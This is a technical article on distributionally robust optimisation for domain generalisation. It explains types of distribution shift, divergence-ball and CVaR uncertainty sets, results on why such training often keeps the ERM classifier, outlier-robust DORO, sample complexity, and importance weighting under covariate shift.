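# Distributionally robust optimisation for domain generalisation and what it assumes about distribution shift

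## Unseen domains, kinds of shift and the worst-case objective

Domain generalisation is the branch of machine learning that trains models for places, periods or populations with no data available at training time. For example, a developer might have labelled data from several hospitals and want one model that also works at a hospital outside the group. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is one way to state that aim mathematically. The developer first specifies a set of distributions that the new hospital's data might follow, which is most of the difficulty, and then picks the model whose highest expected loss across the set is smallest.

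A domain, or environment, is a source of data with its own joint distribution P(X,Y) of inputs X and labels Y. For a model that reads chest X-rays, X is the image, Y records whether the patient has pneumonia, and each hospital is a domain. The risk of a model f with parameters θ in domain e is its expected loss there:

R_e(θ) = E[ℓ(f_θ(X), Y)], where (X,Y) follows P_e

The loss ℓ scores a single prediction, for instance 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the examples from all training domains and minimises the average loss over the pool. A hospital that supplies 80% of the images therefore gets 80% of the weight, and a model can do badly at a small hospital without raising its average loss much.

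Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), describe domain generalisation as training on labelled data from several domains and predicting in another, a formulation they credit to Blanchard and colleagues (2011). Domain adaptation is easier because the developer also has some data from the target domain, often without labels. For the X-ray model, the difference is whether anyone can collect images at the new hospital before training ends. This is often impossible, and Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, point to privacy rules that keep records inside institutions and to outcomes that arrive months after the prediction.

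*Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) describes the training domains as "different but related". Its formal definition covers only the difference, by requiring that the target distribution not equal any training distribution. It leaves open how the target and training distributions are related, so each method has to add its own assumption about that.

### What changes and what stays fixed

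A joint distribution can be factored as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y), and several of the standard names for shifts indicate which factor changes. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, classifies covariate, label, concept and subpopulation shift by what stays stable in each. The term "interventional shift" comes from work on causality. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, use it for any change in P(X,Y) that results from interventions on X, meaning changes to the mechanisms that produce the inputs.

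| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | At the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Distribution of X | Distribution of Y given X | A new scanner gives darker images, but any given image would still receive the same diagnosis |
| Concept | Distribution of Y given X | Nothing in particular | Doctors apply a stricter criterion for pneumonia |
| Label | Distribution of Y | Distribution of X given Y | More patients have pneumonia, and their images look like those of earlier pneumonia patients |
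| Subpopulation | Proportions of groups | Distribution within each group | More of the patients are children, a group already present in the training data |
| Interventional | Mechanism behind one or more inputs | Mechanism behind Y | Staff use the portable scanner for everyone instead of only the sickest |

These kinds overlap. Label shift nearly always changes P(Y|X) too, by Bayes's rule. Suppose that a sign on a mammogram appears in 80% of malignant masses and 10% of benign ones at every hospital. A mass with the sign then has an 87% chance of being malignant at a hospital where 46% of masses are malignant, but a 74% chance at one where 26% are. A model that learned the first figure would be overconfident at the second hospital. Label shift is also the special case of subpopulation shift in which the groups are the classes.

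The portable scanner shows why interventional shift is listed separately. If the training hospitals use the scanner only for patients too ill to walk, its traces in the image predict pneumonia, but they predict nothing at a hospital that uses it for everyone. The mechanism that produces Y, pneumonia, is the same in both settings. P(Y|X) changes because the image contains a feature whose link with the disease depends on hospital routine. Such a feature is spurious in the sense that its relation to Y can differ in other domains.

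Moving a model to a new hospital can cause several of these shifts at once, as in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, the source of the malignancy rates in the example above. In the Duke University test set, 36 of 78 masses were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a data set from the company iCAD. Emory's patients were younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older. All the models compared performed worse when moved to a different institution.

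The paper checks this move against five types of shift that Castro and colleagues proposed for medical imaging in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, and judges all five relevant. Two are changes in the patient population and in the prevalence of the disease. Castro and colleagues describe the other three as acquisition, manifestation and annotation shift. Acquisition shift comes from different scanners or imaging protocols. Manifestation shift is a change in how the disease appears in the body. Annotation shift is a form of concept shift in which two centres would label the same image differently because their grading scales or their readers' experience differ. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution to annotation shift without assumptions about how the labelling changed, and suggest that part of the data may need relabelling. Slavutsky and Blei (2026) similarly point out in *Robust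 Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* that if hospitals use different diagnostic criteria for pneumonia, then in general no feature of the X-ray has the same relation to the diagnosis everywhere.

Duan and colleagues trace a similar mixture of shifts, outside medicine, to a single business decision. A large American online retailer trained a model to predict which customers would stop buying, using people who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 it launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion, having never before offered more than a 20% discount. Later customers had visibly different features, which is covariate shift. Large discounts sent by email had been associated with a higher chance of leaving and were now associated with a lower one. This suggests concept shift, but the evidence is indirect because it compares what two separately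 trained models relied on. The area under the ROC curve (the chance that the model ranks a random leaver above a random stayer) fell from 0.729 to 0.676 for a neural network and from 0.736 to 0.686 for a tree-based model.

Identifying the kind of shift matters because the remedies differ. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, note that simply recalibrating a model's outputs can often correct for a change in prevalence, but can badly damage the model if the real cause is a new scanner. The two are easy to confuse because a change in image quality can alter the model's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence. In their mammography experiments, with 250 exams from the shifted set, a test on the model's outputs detected only 25% of scanner changes. Tests on image features detected at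 least 80%, unless the features came from an untrained network. All of these tests need images from the new site, which are not available in domain generalisation, so the developer has to decide in advance which shifts to prepare for.

### From an average to a worst case

Minimising the average training loss makes sense if test data follow the pooled training distribution. In domain generalisation, the developer wants a low risk R_Q under a test distribution Q that nobody has sampled, so there are no test samples to average over.

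One way to handle unseen domains is to assume a distribution over domains. In the theory that Blanchard and colleagues began, and that Wang and colleagues summarise, training hospitals and future hospitals are all random draws from one population of hospitals, and the goal is a low average risk over that population. Slavutsky and Blei take this approach too. It has two drawbacks for a developer with few sources. The first is that, in the bound Wang and colleagues give, part of the estimation error shrinks only with the square root of the number of domains, however many patients each one contributes. Going from 4 hospitals to 400 would cut that part by a factor of ten, but a hundred times more patients at the same 4 would not reduce it. The second is that a model with low average risk can still perform very poorly at some hospitals.

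DRO drops the distribution over domains and keeps only a list of candidates. With U for the uncertainty set, the objective is

min over θ of sup over Q in U of R_Q(θ)

where "sup" is the maximum, or the least upper bound if no single distribution attains it. Krueger and colleagues call U a perturbation set, and much of operations research calls it an ambiguity set. If U contains only the training distribution P, the objective reduces to ordinary expected risk. Adding distributions to U can only raise the optimal value, so a wider set gives a guarantee that covers more and promises less.

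Suppose model A errs on 5% of patients at a hospital much like the training data and 40% at one with older equipment, while model B errs on 10% and 15%. If U contains both hospitals, DRO picks B because its worst-case error is 15%, compared with 40% for A, but if U contains only the first hospital, DRO picks A. In general, the chosen model's risk on the real test distribution cannot exceed the optimal value of the objective if that distribution lies in U, but the objective gives no guarantee for distributions outside U.

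The worst-case objective is older than its use in machine learning. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) begins its history with the stochastic programs of Beale and Dantzig in 1955, which minimise an expected cost under a known distribution. Practitioners rarely know the distribution. In 1973 Soyster proposed replacing it with a set of possible parameter values and planning for the worst one. This is robust optimisation, and it can be very cautious because it treats every value in the set alike. DRO combines the two approaches by minimising the worst expected cost over a set of distributions. Herbert Scarf had already done this in 1958 for a newsvendor ordering stock with only the mean and variance of demand known. Early sets fixed a few moments, but very different distributions can share the same moments, so the sets included implausible cases. From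 about 2013 researchers turned to sets of distributions within some radius of the observed data, which the user can tune. Others connected DRO to regularisation and to adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to mislead it.

In the setting that Kuhn and colleagues describe, the data come from the true distribution and the neighbourhood covers sampling error. As data accumulate, the radius can shrink to zero, which recovers the ordinary problem. This doesn't work for a new hospital, because even ten times as many patients from the training hospitals would only improve the estimate of those hospitals' distributions, without reducing their distance from the new hospital's. The radius therefore has to come from a judgement about how far domains differ.

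Methods for domain generalisation fill the uncertainty set U with reweighted versions of the training data inside an f-divergence ball, changes to the inputs alone, distributions inside a Wasserstein ball, mixtures of known groups, extrapolations beyond those mixtures, or stated interventions in a causal model. Duan and colleagues note that a set that is too broad makes the model so conservative that it fits the data poorly, while one that is too narrow misses the shifts that matter.

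### Why some assumption is unavoidable

A short argument, close to one that Zhao gives, shows that no method can work on every possible new domain.

Let A be a set of inputs that never occur in the training domains, and suppose that all inputs in the target domain come from A. Let g be any rule that assigns a label of 0 or 1 to each input in A. Consider two possible targets with the same inputs. In the first, the correct label of x is g(x); in the second, it is 1 − g(x). The training data are the same in both cases, so the learner produces the same predictor f. At each x in A, f(x) is right for one target and wrong for the other, so the two error rates add up to 1. At least one of them is therefore 1/2 or more, which means that f does no better than a coin toss in the worst case. If only a share q of the target's inputs falls in A, then by the same argument the larger error rate is at least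 q/2.

This argument holds for any training set size and any kind of model. It also holds under covariate shift, because the training data don't determine P(Y|X) where X never occurred, so both targets are consistent with an unchanged P(Y|X). *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) uses the same fact to prove that no algorithm is guaranteed to find a useful representation of the data without some information about the target. If concept shift is possible, the argument holds even without new inputs, because one target can keep the training labels and the other can reverse them.

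Unlabelled target data would not distinguish the two targets, since their inputs are identical. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves a stronger result for this easier setting, where the learner has such data. It considers three assumptions, namely that the input distributions are similar, that some single classifier in the model class does well on both domains, and that P(Y|X) is the same in both. If either of the first two fails, the remaining two do not guarantee a low target error. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives a bound for the case where the inputs are dissimilar. Even for model classes as simple as thresholds on a line, for every learner and every sample size, some labelling satisfies the remaining assumptions and still gives the learner a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

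Ben David and colleagues also examine a natural fix, reweighting the training examples so that their inputs resemble the target's. They construct pairs of tasks that look the same from the available training data, but reweighting greatly helps performance on one and seriously harms it on the other.

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) considers relaxing the worst-case requirement by allowing the learner some errors or by sampling the training and test data at random. Neither change removes the difficulty by itself. A guarantee still needs structural assumptions that connect the region the learner has seen with the region where it must predict.

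The argument concerns guarantees, so models can still do well at new hospitals. Almost every X-ray has a combination of pixels that never occurred before, yet models classify many of them correctly because similar images usually have similar diagnoses. This is an assumption about the world. It is a good one for images from the same scanner, but less safe when a new machine changes what counts as similar.

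### Three meanings of "no assumption"

Claims that a method makes no assumption about the shift are nonetheless common, and they can mean quite different things.

Read literally, the phrase means that U contains every distribution over inputs and labels. The supremum is then the loss on the worst combination of input and label. Suppose the model outputs a probability p of pneumonia and has the usual logarithmic loss, which is −log p if the patient has the disease and −log(1 − p) if not. The larger of these is at least log 2, and equals log 2 only when p = 1/2. The model with the lowest worst-case loss therefore ignores the training data and gives every patient a 50% chance of pneumonia.

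More often the phrase means that U is a ball around the joint distribution P(X,Y), with no kind of shift specified. Such a ball can contain changes in the inputs, the labels and the relation between them together, as long as the total change stays within the radius. This helps when the developer cannot tell which kind of shift to expect. But the developer still makes assumptions by choosing the radius and the distance, which determines which changes count as small. Slightly darkening every image is a tiny change under a distance that measures how much pixel values differ, but an enormous one under a distance that only compares how often each exact image occurs. Duan and colleagues prefer to specify the shifts, and build a set with separate limits on covariate shift and concept shift to reflect the changes they expect in the task.

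The phrase can also mean that the training domains define the set. Krueger and colleagues present this as an alternative to fixing assumptions in advance, using differences among the observed domains to indicate what may vary later. If U consists of mixtures of the training domains, it covers any kind of shift that occurs between them, including concept shift. It is also far smaller than a ball in which the probability of every data point can vary separately, because it has at most one direction of variation per domain, however many pixels an image has. This approach requires the training domains to differ in the ways that will matter later. Krueger and colleagues assume that they do, but allow later shifts to be larger than the observed ones.

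Duan and colleagues suggest that a firm with a single source of data can split its records by period and treat each period as a domain. The retailer's case shows how this can go wrong. If the retailer had split its customer records from January to September 2012 this way, every period would have had discounts of 20% or less, and no mixture of those periods would have contained a customer who came for two free items.

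## Divergence balls and reweighted training data

A ball around the joint distribution P(X,Y), which names no kind of shift, needs a measure of distance. A common choice is an f-divergence, which depends only on the ratio r = q/p of the densities of Q and P at each pair of input and label:

D(Q‖P) = E_P[φ(r(X,Y))]

Here φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. It is usually written f, but f already stands for the model. The function φ(r) = r log r gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and φ(r) = (r − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. The uncertainty set contains every Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ δ.

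The ratio r can vary with the input, the label or both. Suppose 80% of the training patients with a hazy patch on their X-ray have pneumonia. If Q gives a weight of 0.5 to those with the disease and 3 to those without it, 40% of patients with the patch have pneumonia under Q. This is concept shift, and the ball contains Q if δ is large enough.

### The adversary's weights

The expected loss under Q equals a weighted average under P, E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[rℓ], so the worst case over the ball is a problem about weights:

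sup over r of E_P[rℓ], subject to r ≥ 0, E_P[r] = 1 and E_P[φ(r)] ≤ δ

With N training examples, this means choosing weights r_1, …, r_N that average 1 and maximise the weighted loss. Researchers describe the problem as a game between the learner and an imaginary adversary who sets the weights. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the limit δ to the adversary's budget for reweighting.

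For the KL ball, the weights have a simple form. Let γ be the Lagrange multiplier for the budget and μ the one for the average weight. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives ℓ − γ(log r + 1) − μ = 0, and therefore

r = exp(ℓ/γ) / E_P[exp(ℓ/γ)]

The weight grows exponentially with the loss, and a binary search finds the γ at which the KL divergence reaches its limit. Suppose a model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.9 for nine patients in ten and 0.1 for the tenth. The logarithmic losses are 0.105 and 2.303, with an average of 0.325. With γ = 1, the weights are 0.56 and 5. The badly diagnosed tenth of patients then makes up half of Q, the expected loss under Q is 1.204, and the KL divergence between Q and P is 0.51.

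Conditional value at risk (CVaR) comes from a φ that is 0 up to r = 1/α and infinite beyond it. Weights cost nothing below this cap, so the adversary gives 1/α to the α share of examples with the highest losses and 0 to all the others. The result is the average loss over the worst α share, which is also equal to

min over η of η + E_P[max(ℓ − η, 0)]/α

where the best η is the loss at the edge of the tail. As Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain, this uncertainty set contains every subpopulation that makes up at least α of P. In the example above, the worst fifth of patients consists of the badly diagnosed tenth and another tenth with the low loss, so CVaR at α = 0.2 is again 1.204.

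In all these sets Q is a reweighting of P, so it gives no probability to inputs that P never produces. If no training hospital has a scanner that produces darker images, no Q in the ball includes such images, however large δ is. On a finite sample the restriction is tighter, because the adversary can only change the weight of each training image, and each image keeps its label.

### Why the best classifier stays the same

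Even for shifts inside the ball, the protection can be much weaker than the worst-case objective suggests. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove that in classification this kind of training still aims at the classifier that is best for the training distribution.

Their Theorem 1 concerns the 0-1 loss, whose average is the error rate. All errors have the same loss, so the adversary gains nothing by favouring one error over another. Because φ is convex, spreading the extra weight equally over the errors uses the least budget. The worst-case error rate therefore depends only on how many errors a model makes, not on which patients they affect. It rises with the ordinary error rate until it reaches 100%.

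With CVaR at α = 0.2, the adversary can multiply the weight of each error by up to five. An ordinary error rate of 10% becomes 50%, 15% becomes 75%, and 20% or more becomes 100%. Models at 100% tie, but otherwise the ranking is the same as by ordinary error rate.

This ranking can be wrong for a developer who cares about performance at each hospital. Suppose an older hospital supplies 20% of the training data. Model A is wrong on half of that hospital's patients and on none elsewhere, for an overall error rate of 10%, while model B is wrong on 15% of patients at every hospital. If future patients come from one of these hospitals, the highest error rate is 50% for A and 15% for B. CVaR still ranks A above B, because its value is 50% for A and 75% for B. The 75% is B's error rate on a population in which B is wrong on three out of four patients, and none of the hospitals has such a population.

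Theorem 1 holds for any class of models, and for both P and the training sample. A developer who tunes a model by its worst-case error rate over the ball will therefore pick the settings with the lowest ordinary error rate. The theorem requires all mistakes to count equally. If a missed pneumonia is weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, two models with the same number of errors can have different worst-case losses.

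Training normally uses a smooth surrogate in place of the 0-1 loss. Theorem 2 covers an idealised version of this, assuming that the learner knows P exactly and can choose any measurable function, and that φ is differentiable. The surrogate must treat the classes symmetrically and be classification-calibrated, meaning that minimising its average gives the classifier with the lowest possible error rate. The logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses qualify. Under these conditions, some minimiser of the worst-case loss makes the same predictions as the best classifier for P, and every minimiser does so wherever the worst-case distribution puts probability.

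Suppose that 70% of patients with one kind of image have pneumonia. Ordinary training with the logarithmic loss then predicts a probability of 70% for that image. If the adversary can multiply weights by at most 1.25, the share without pneumonia can grow from 30% to 37.5%, and the prediction with the lowest worst-case loss is 62.5%. A higher cap moves the prediction closer to 50% but never past it, because at 50% both labels have the same loss and the adversary gains nothing by shifting weight between them. The model becomes less confident, but its diagnosis and its error rate at a 50% cut-off do not change. The lower confidence can still matter in practice, because a doctor who treats patients only above 65% would treat these patients at a prediction of 70% but not at 62.5%.

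Theorem 3 holds even with limited data and a restricted model, provided that the loss is differentiable and the model has a single numerical output, as binary classifiers can. The gradient of the worst-case loss is the average of r_i∇ℓ_i over the training examples, where each weight r_i is a non-decreasing function h of the loss ℓ_i. At the same parameter values, ordinary training has the same gradient if it uses a steeper loss, whose slope is h(ℓ) times the original slope. Any stationary point of the DRO problem is therefore also a stationary point of ordinary training with the steeper loss.

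For the KL ball, h is proportional to exp(ℓ/γ). The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is positive for a correct prediction. With γ = 1, its steeper version is e^(−m) plus a constant. This is the exponential loss that the classification algorithm AdaBoost minimises, and Blanchet and colleagues list AdaBoost among the familiar methods that are distributionally robust in a precise sense.

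If the original loss is convex, calibrated and a function of the margin, the steeper loss is also calibrated under a mild condition, which always holds for the KL ball. DRO then amounts to ordinary training with another surrogate for the same error rate. The two trained classifiers can still differ. If the model class cannot represent the best classifier, training has to trade errors on some examples against errors on others, and a steeper loss can lead to a different trade-off that happens to help a minority.

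### Adding structure to the shift

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the adversary's freedom to weight every example separately. They propose that the developer sort the training examples into categories z, such as by class or place of collection, and assume that only the proportions of the categories change. The distribution within each category then stays fixed, q(x,y|z) = p(x,y|z), so all the examples in a category share one weight.

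For a chi-squared ball of small radius δ, the worst-case error rate is the ordinary error rate R plus √δ times a standard deviation. If every example has its own weight, that standard deviation is √(R(1 − R)), which depends only on R. If the weights are set by category, it is the standard deviation of the error rates across categories, which can differ greatly between two models with the same R.

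Hu and colleagues compared the methods using linear classifiers, a KL radius of 0.5 and 50 random splits of each data set. Each cell in the table gives the ordinary error rate in per cent, followed by the worst-case error rate when the category proportions shift.

| Data set and categories | Ordinary training | Separate weights | Category weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by class | 15.3 / 30.4 | 15.4 / 30.4 | 18.7 / 19.1 |
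| Blood, by class | 22.4 / 62.3 | 26.7 / 53.5 | 33.4 / 36.7 |
| Satimage, by class | 25.2 / 39.5 | 30.8 / 47.9 | 32.2 / 39.6 |
| Letter, by subclass | 17.5 / 52.1 | 28.0 / 60.1 | 34.2 / 43.0 |

Separate weights gave a higher ordinary error rate than ERM in all twelve comparisons, and usually did not lower the worst-case error rate. Category weights lowered the worst-case error rate in every comparison except Satimage by class. However, the tests used the same categories, divergence and radius as the training, so they show protection only against the shift that the developer specified. Category weights also sometimes raised the ordinary error rate substantially, nearly doubling it on Letter.

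### Outliers and DORO

Hu and colleagues suggest that separate weights did badly because the steeper loss is very sensitive to outliers. If a healthy patient's record wrongly lists pneumonia, any good model will have a high loss on that record, and the adversary will give it a large weight.

Blanchet and colleagues trace the conflict to whether the distribution changes before or after training. DRO is designed for a shift that happens after training, so it maximises the loss over possible distributions. Classical robust statistics is designed to correct contamination that happened before training, so it minimises the loss over plausible clean distributions. A high-loss record therefore gets the most weight under DRO and the least under classical robust statistics.

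Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, tested the effect of outliers on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. On the 5,049 original training examples, CVaR and chi-squared DRO were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. Both DRO methods became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM changed only slightly but both DRO methods became much worse. The removal alone is weak evidence, because it also discards people who are merely hard to predict. Flipping labels is a better test because the flipped labels are certainly wrong.

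The DORO method combines the two views of robustness. It assumes that a share ε of the training data comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution. In each batch, the algorithm discards the share ε of examples with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. With 1,000 patients, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.2, CVaR-DORO would ignore the 10 highest losses and average the next 198.

Zhai and colleagues also used CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, and CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments. They measured average accuracy and accuracy in the worst of 16 overlapping groups. The table gives both as percentages.

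| Method | CelebA, average / worst group | CivilComments, average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.0 / 53.9 | 92.0 / 64.6 |
| CVaR | 82.8 / 66.4 | 89.1 / 63.9 |
| CVaR-DORO | 92.9 / 72.2 | 90.5 / 68.0 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 83.9 / 67.8 | 90.1 / 65.6 |
| Chi-squared DORO | 82.2 / 68.3 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

On CelebA, CVaR-DORO recovered most of the average accuracy that CVaR had lost and did better in the worst group. Training was also steadier than with CVaR, though less steady than with ERM. The standard deviation of average accuracy between epochs was 11.5 percentage points for CVaR, 4.0 for CVaR-DORO and 0.7 for ERM.

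These results overstate what a developer without group labels could achieve. Zhai and colleagues trained their models without group labels but used them to choose the final models, which they selected by worst-group accuracy on validation data. They tried several ways of choosing models without group labels and found none satisfactory.

Discarding high losses can also remove a rare group that the model handles badly, because such a group can look like a set of errors. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, so ε = 0.01 would be enough to discard all of it. The bound that Zhai and colleagues prove on the worst group's risk reflects this problem. It is the larger of two terms, three times the CVaR-DORO risk and (3σ/α)√(ε/(1 − ε)), where α is the share of the smallest group and σ² bounds the average squared loss. With α = 0.008 and ε = 0.005, the second term is about 27σ,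 which is too large to be useful.

### The price in data

Even without outliers, the worst-case loss is harder to estimate than an average because it depends on rare, high-loss events. Duchi and Namkoong quantify this for functions φ that grow like r^k, with k > 1. A smaller k makes large weights cheaper and so enlarges the ball. With n training examples and a bounded loss, the learned model's worst-case risk exceeds the lowest achievable one by about

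n^(−1/max(2, k*)), where k* = k/(k − 1)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method has a better rate in n across all training distributions. For the chi-squared ball, k and k* are both 2, which gives the usual 1/√n, and four times as much data halves the excess. With k = 1.5, halving it takes eight times as much data, and with k = 1.2 it takes 64 times as much. The result is less discouraging for a single fixed P. Under smoothness conditions, the error of the learned parameters eventually shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate.

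Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, extends the analysis to other divergences. The problem is to estimate the worst-case mean of a quantity between −B and B to within a precision t. An ordinary mean takes about B²/t² examples. Over a divergence ball, any method needs at least about

B²/t² + (B/t)·G(δB/t)

where G is the inverse of the function φ(r)/r. Li proves matching upper bounds for CVaR, the KL divergence and the r^k family. For CVaR, about B²/(αt²) examples are enough, so a tail of 1% can take a hundred times as many as an ordinary mean. For the r^k family, the second term becomes (B/t)^k*, in agreement with Duchi and Namkoong's rate.

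For the KL ball, φ(r)/r grows only like log r, which makes both G and the number of examples needed in the hardest cases exponential. A KL ball of radius 0.5 contains a Q under which a one-in-a-million event happens about 5% of the time. A sample of 10,000 patients would almost certainly contain no such event, so it would provide no information about the event's effect on the worst case.

Total variation and the Hellinger distance are harder still. For both, φ(r)/r stays bounded, so an event of probability p can change the worst case by a fixed amount however small p is. Detecting the event takes on the order of 1/p examples, and Li proves that no fixed sample size is enough for every P. If the divergence is defined more broadly, so that Q can put probability where P has none, the required sample size no longer depends on P.

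Duchi and Namkoong's upper bound for learning also does not cover some simple models. It depends on how many functions it takes to approximate every loss function in the class, and under the 0-1 loss this number is infinite even for classifiers that label one interval of a line as positive. *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) instead uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random noise. The resulting bound can cover cases where the earlier argument fails, but it shrinks more slowly, as n^(−1/(2k*)), which is n^(−1/4) for the chi-squared ball. This is an upper bound, so the true rate may be faster.

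### Protection for unknown minorities

Joint balls are easiest to justify when the training loss is also the loss that matters, as is often true in regression. The adversary can then put more weight on large errors than on small ones, and Theorem 1 no longer applies. Joint balls also need no group labels. If α is at most the smallest group's share, CVaR is an upper bound on the average loss of every group, including groups the developer doesn't know about.

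Duchi and Namkoong illustrate the effect with a result about estimating a mean. Suppose a measurement is centred on 0 for 90% of people and on 10 for the other 10%, with the same normally distributed noise in both groups. The single prediction with the lowest average squared error is 1. As α falls towards zero, the CVaR prediction approaches 5, which minimises the larger of the two groups' losses, even though the learner does not know who belongs to which group.

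They found a similar trade-off when predicting violent crime rates from 122 characteristics of American communities, using absolute error as the loss in both training and testing. Over 50 random splits of the data, a larger chi-squared radius slowly raised the median error and lowered the largest errors. The method helps only when the model cannot fit the whole population well at once. If inputs and outcome are jointly normal with mean zero, ordinary least squares already minimises the worst-case loss for every f-divergence, so optimising over the ball gives the same model.

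Duchi and Namkoong consider the choice of φ and δ the most important limitation of the approach, and doubt that users can justify a particular φ. One of their heuristics is to sort the training examples by outcome into five equal groups, hold out part of each, and pick the settings with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group.

They also report a gain in classification. They trained digit classifiers on 60,000 handwritten images, after replacing up to 10% of them with typed digits without marking which were typed. With 10% typed digits, chi-squared DRO lowered the error rate on typed test digits from 2.1% to 0.61% and raised it on handwritten ones by at most 0.2 percentage points. The gain is compatible with Hu and colleagues' theorems, because the classifier was linear in features from a neural network and had a limit on its weights, so a steeper loss could lead to a different compromise.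 Reweighting handwritten digits cannot produce typed ones, and with no typed digits in the training data, the error rate on typed test digits barely moved, from 17.35% to 16.78%, while on typed sixes it rose from 35.63% to 38.39%.

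## Covariate shift, where only the inputs change

An adversary who can reweight whole records can make a rare label common. Fixing P(Y|X) restricts the uncertainty set to distributions of the form q(x)p(y|x), so the adversary must give all patients with the same inputs the same weight, whatever their diagnosis.

Let r_f(x) = E[ℓ(f(x),Y) | X = x] be the conditional risk, meaning the expected loss of model f on patients with inputs x. Under covariate shift, r_f is the same in every domain, so the risk in a new domain Q is the average of r_f over that domain's inputs, R_Q(f) = E_Q[r_f(X)].

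### Importance weighting

If the developer has unlabelled inputs from the target hospital, they can estimate the ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) and use it to weight the training examples. The weighted training loss then has the target risk as its expected value:

E_P[w(X)ℓ(f(X),Y)] = R_Q(f)

Suppose 80% of the training patients are young and 20% are old, while the target hospital has 20% young and 80% old. The weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for young patients and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for old ones. A model that errs on 5% of young patients and 20% of old ones has an error rate of 8% on the training data. The weighted error rate is 0.8 × 0.25 × 5% + 0.2 × 4 × 20% = 17%, which is its error rate at the target hospital.

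Weighting increases the variance of the estimate, which now depends mostly on the 20% of training patients who are old. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, analyse this increase through the second moment of the weights, E_P[w²]. Here it is 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25, so the weights have a variance of 2.25. Roughly, n weighted examples are equivalent to n/E_P[w²] ordinary ones, so 1,000 training patients are equivalent to about 308. If the ratio of young to old patients goes from 95/5 in training to 5/95 in the target, they are equivalent to 55, and from 99/1 to 1/99, only 10. If the training data contains no old patients, the weight for them is undefined and no weighting can recover the target risk.

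Continuous inputs can make the problem worse. If the training and target inputs are both normally distributed with the same spread, a difference in means of two standard deviations gives the weights a second moment of about 55, and three standard deviations gives about 8,100. If the spreads differ, Cortes and colleagues show that the weights have finite variance only when the training standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. In a two-dimensional simulation, learning succeeded fairly quickly with a ratio of 0.75, but with a ratio of 0.3 the error rate was still close to 50% after 5,000 training examples, because a few extreme points had almost all the weight.

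A common compromise is to raise the weights to a power λ between 0 (ordinary training) and 1 (full weighting). With λ = 0.5, the weights in the age example become 0.5 and 2, which is equivalent to training for a 50/50 mix. The effective sample size is then about 640 of the 1,000 patients, but the model is no longer fitted to the target's mix. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, combine least-squares fits for several values of λ instead of choosing one. They prove that when no model in the class is correct, the result approaches the best possible weighted average of those fits as the data grow. When the class does contain the correct model, the result ends up close to the unweighted fit.

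Weights can also correct for shifts in inputs that are irrelevant to the prediction, which raises the risk. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) analyses a model in which each irrelevant input that shifts multiplies the leading term of the risk by 1 + τ²/3, where τ is the size of its shift. Ten such inputs with τ = 0.9 multiply that term by about eleven. The remedy is to learn a representation that leaves out those inputs and to compute the weights from that representation.

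### When ordinary training is enough

Zhang and colleagues' method moves towards the unweighted fit for a reason that also applies to DRO. Suppose the model class contains a predictor f* whose conditional risk is the lowest possible at every x, so that r_{f*}(x) ≤ r_f(x) for any other model f. Averaging over any input distribution preserves this inequality, so f* has the lowest average risk on every target that shares P(Y|X) and the lowest worst-case risk over any set of such targets. If the training inputs cover the target's, ordinary training approaches f* as the data grow, and specifying an uncertainty set has no benefit in the long run.

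Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a version of this for finite samples. Their setting is a parametric model that contains the true P(Y|X), and they train it by ordinary maximum likelihood on the source data alone. For large enough n, and up to constants and a logarithmic factor, its excess risk on the target is at most

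Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n

where I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices under the source and target inputs. The first indicates how precisely the source data determine the parameters, and the second how much errors in the parameters matter on the target. They also prove that no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, even if it knows the target inputs.

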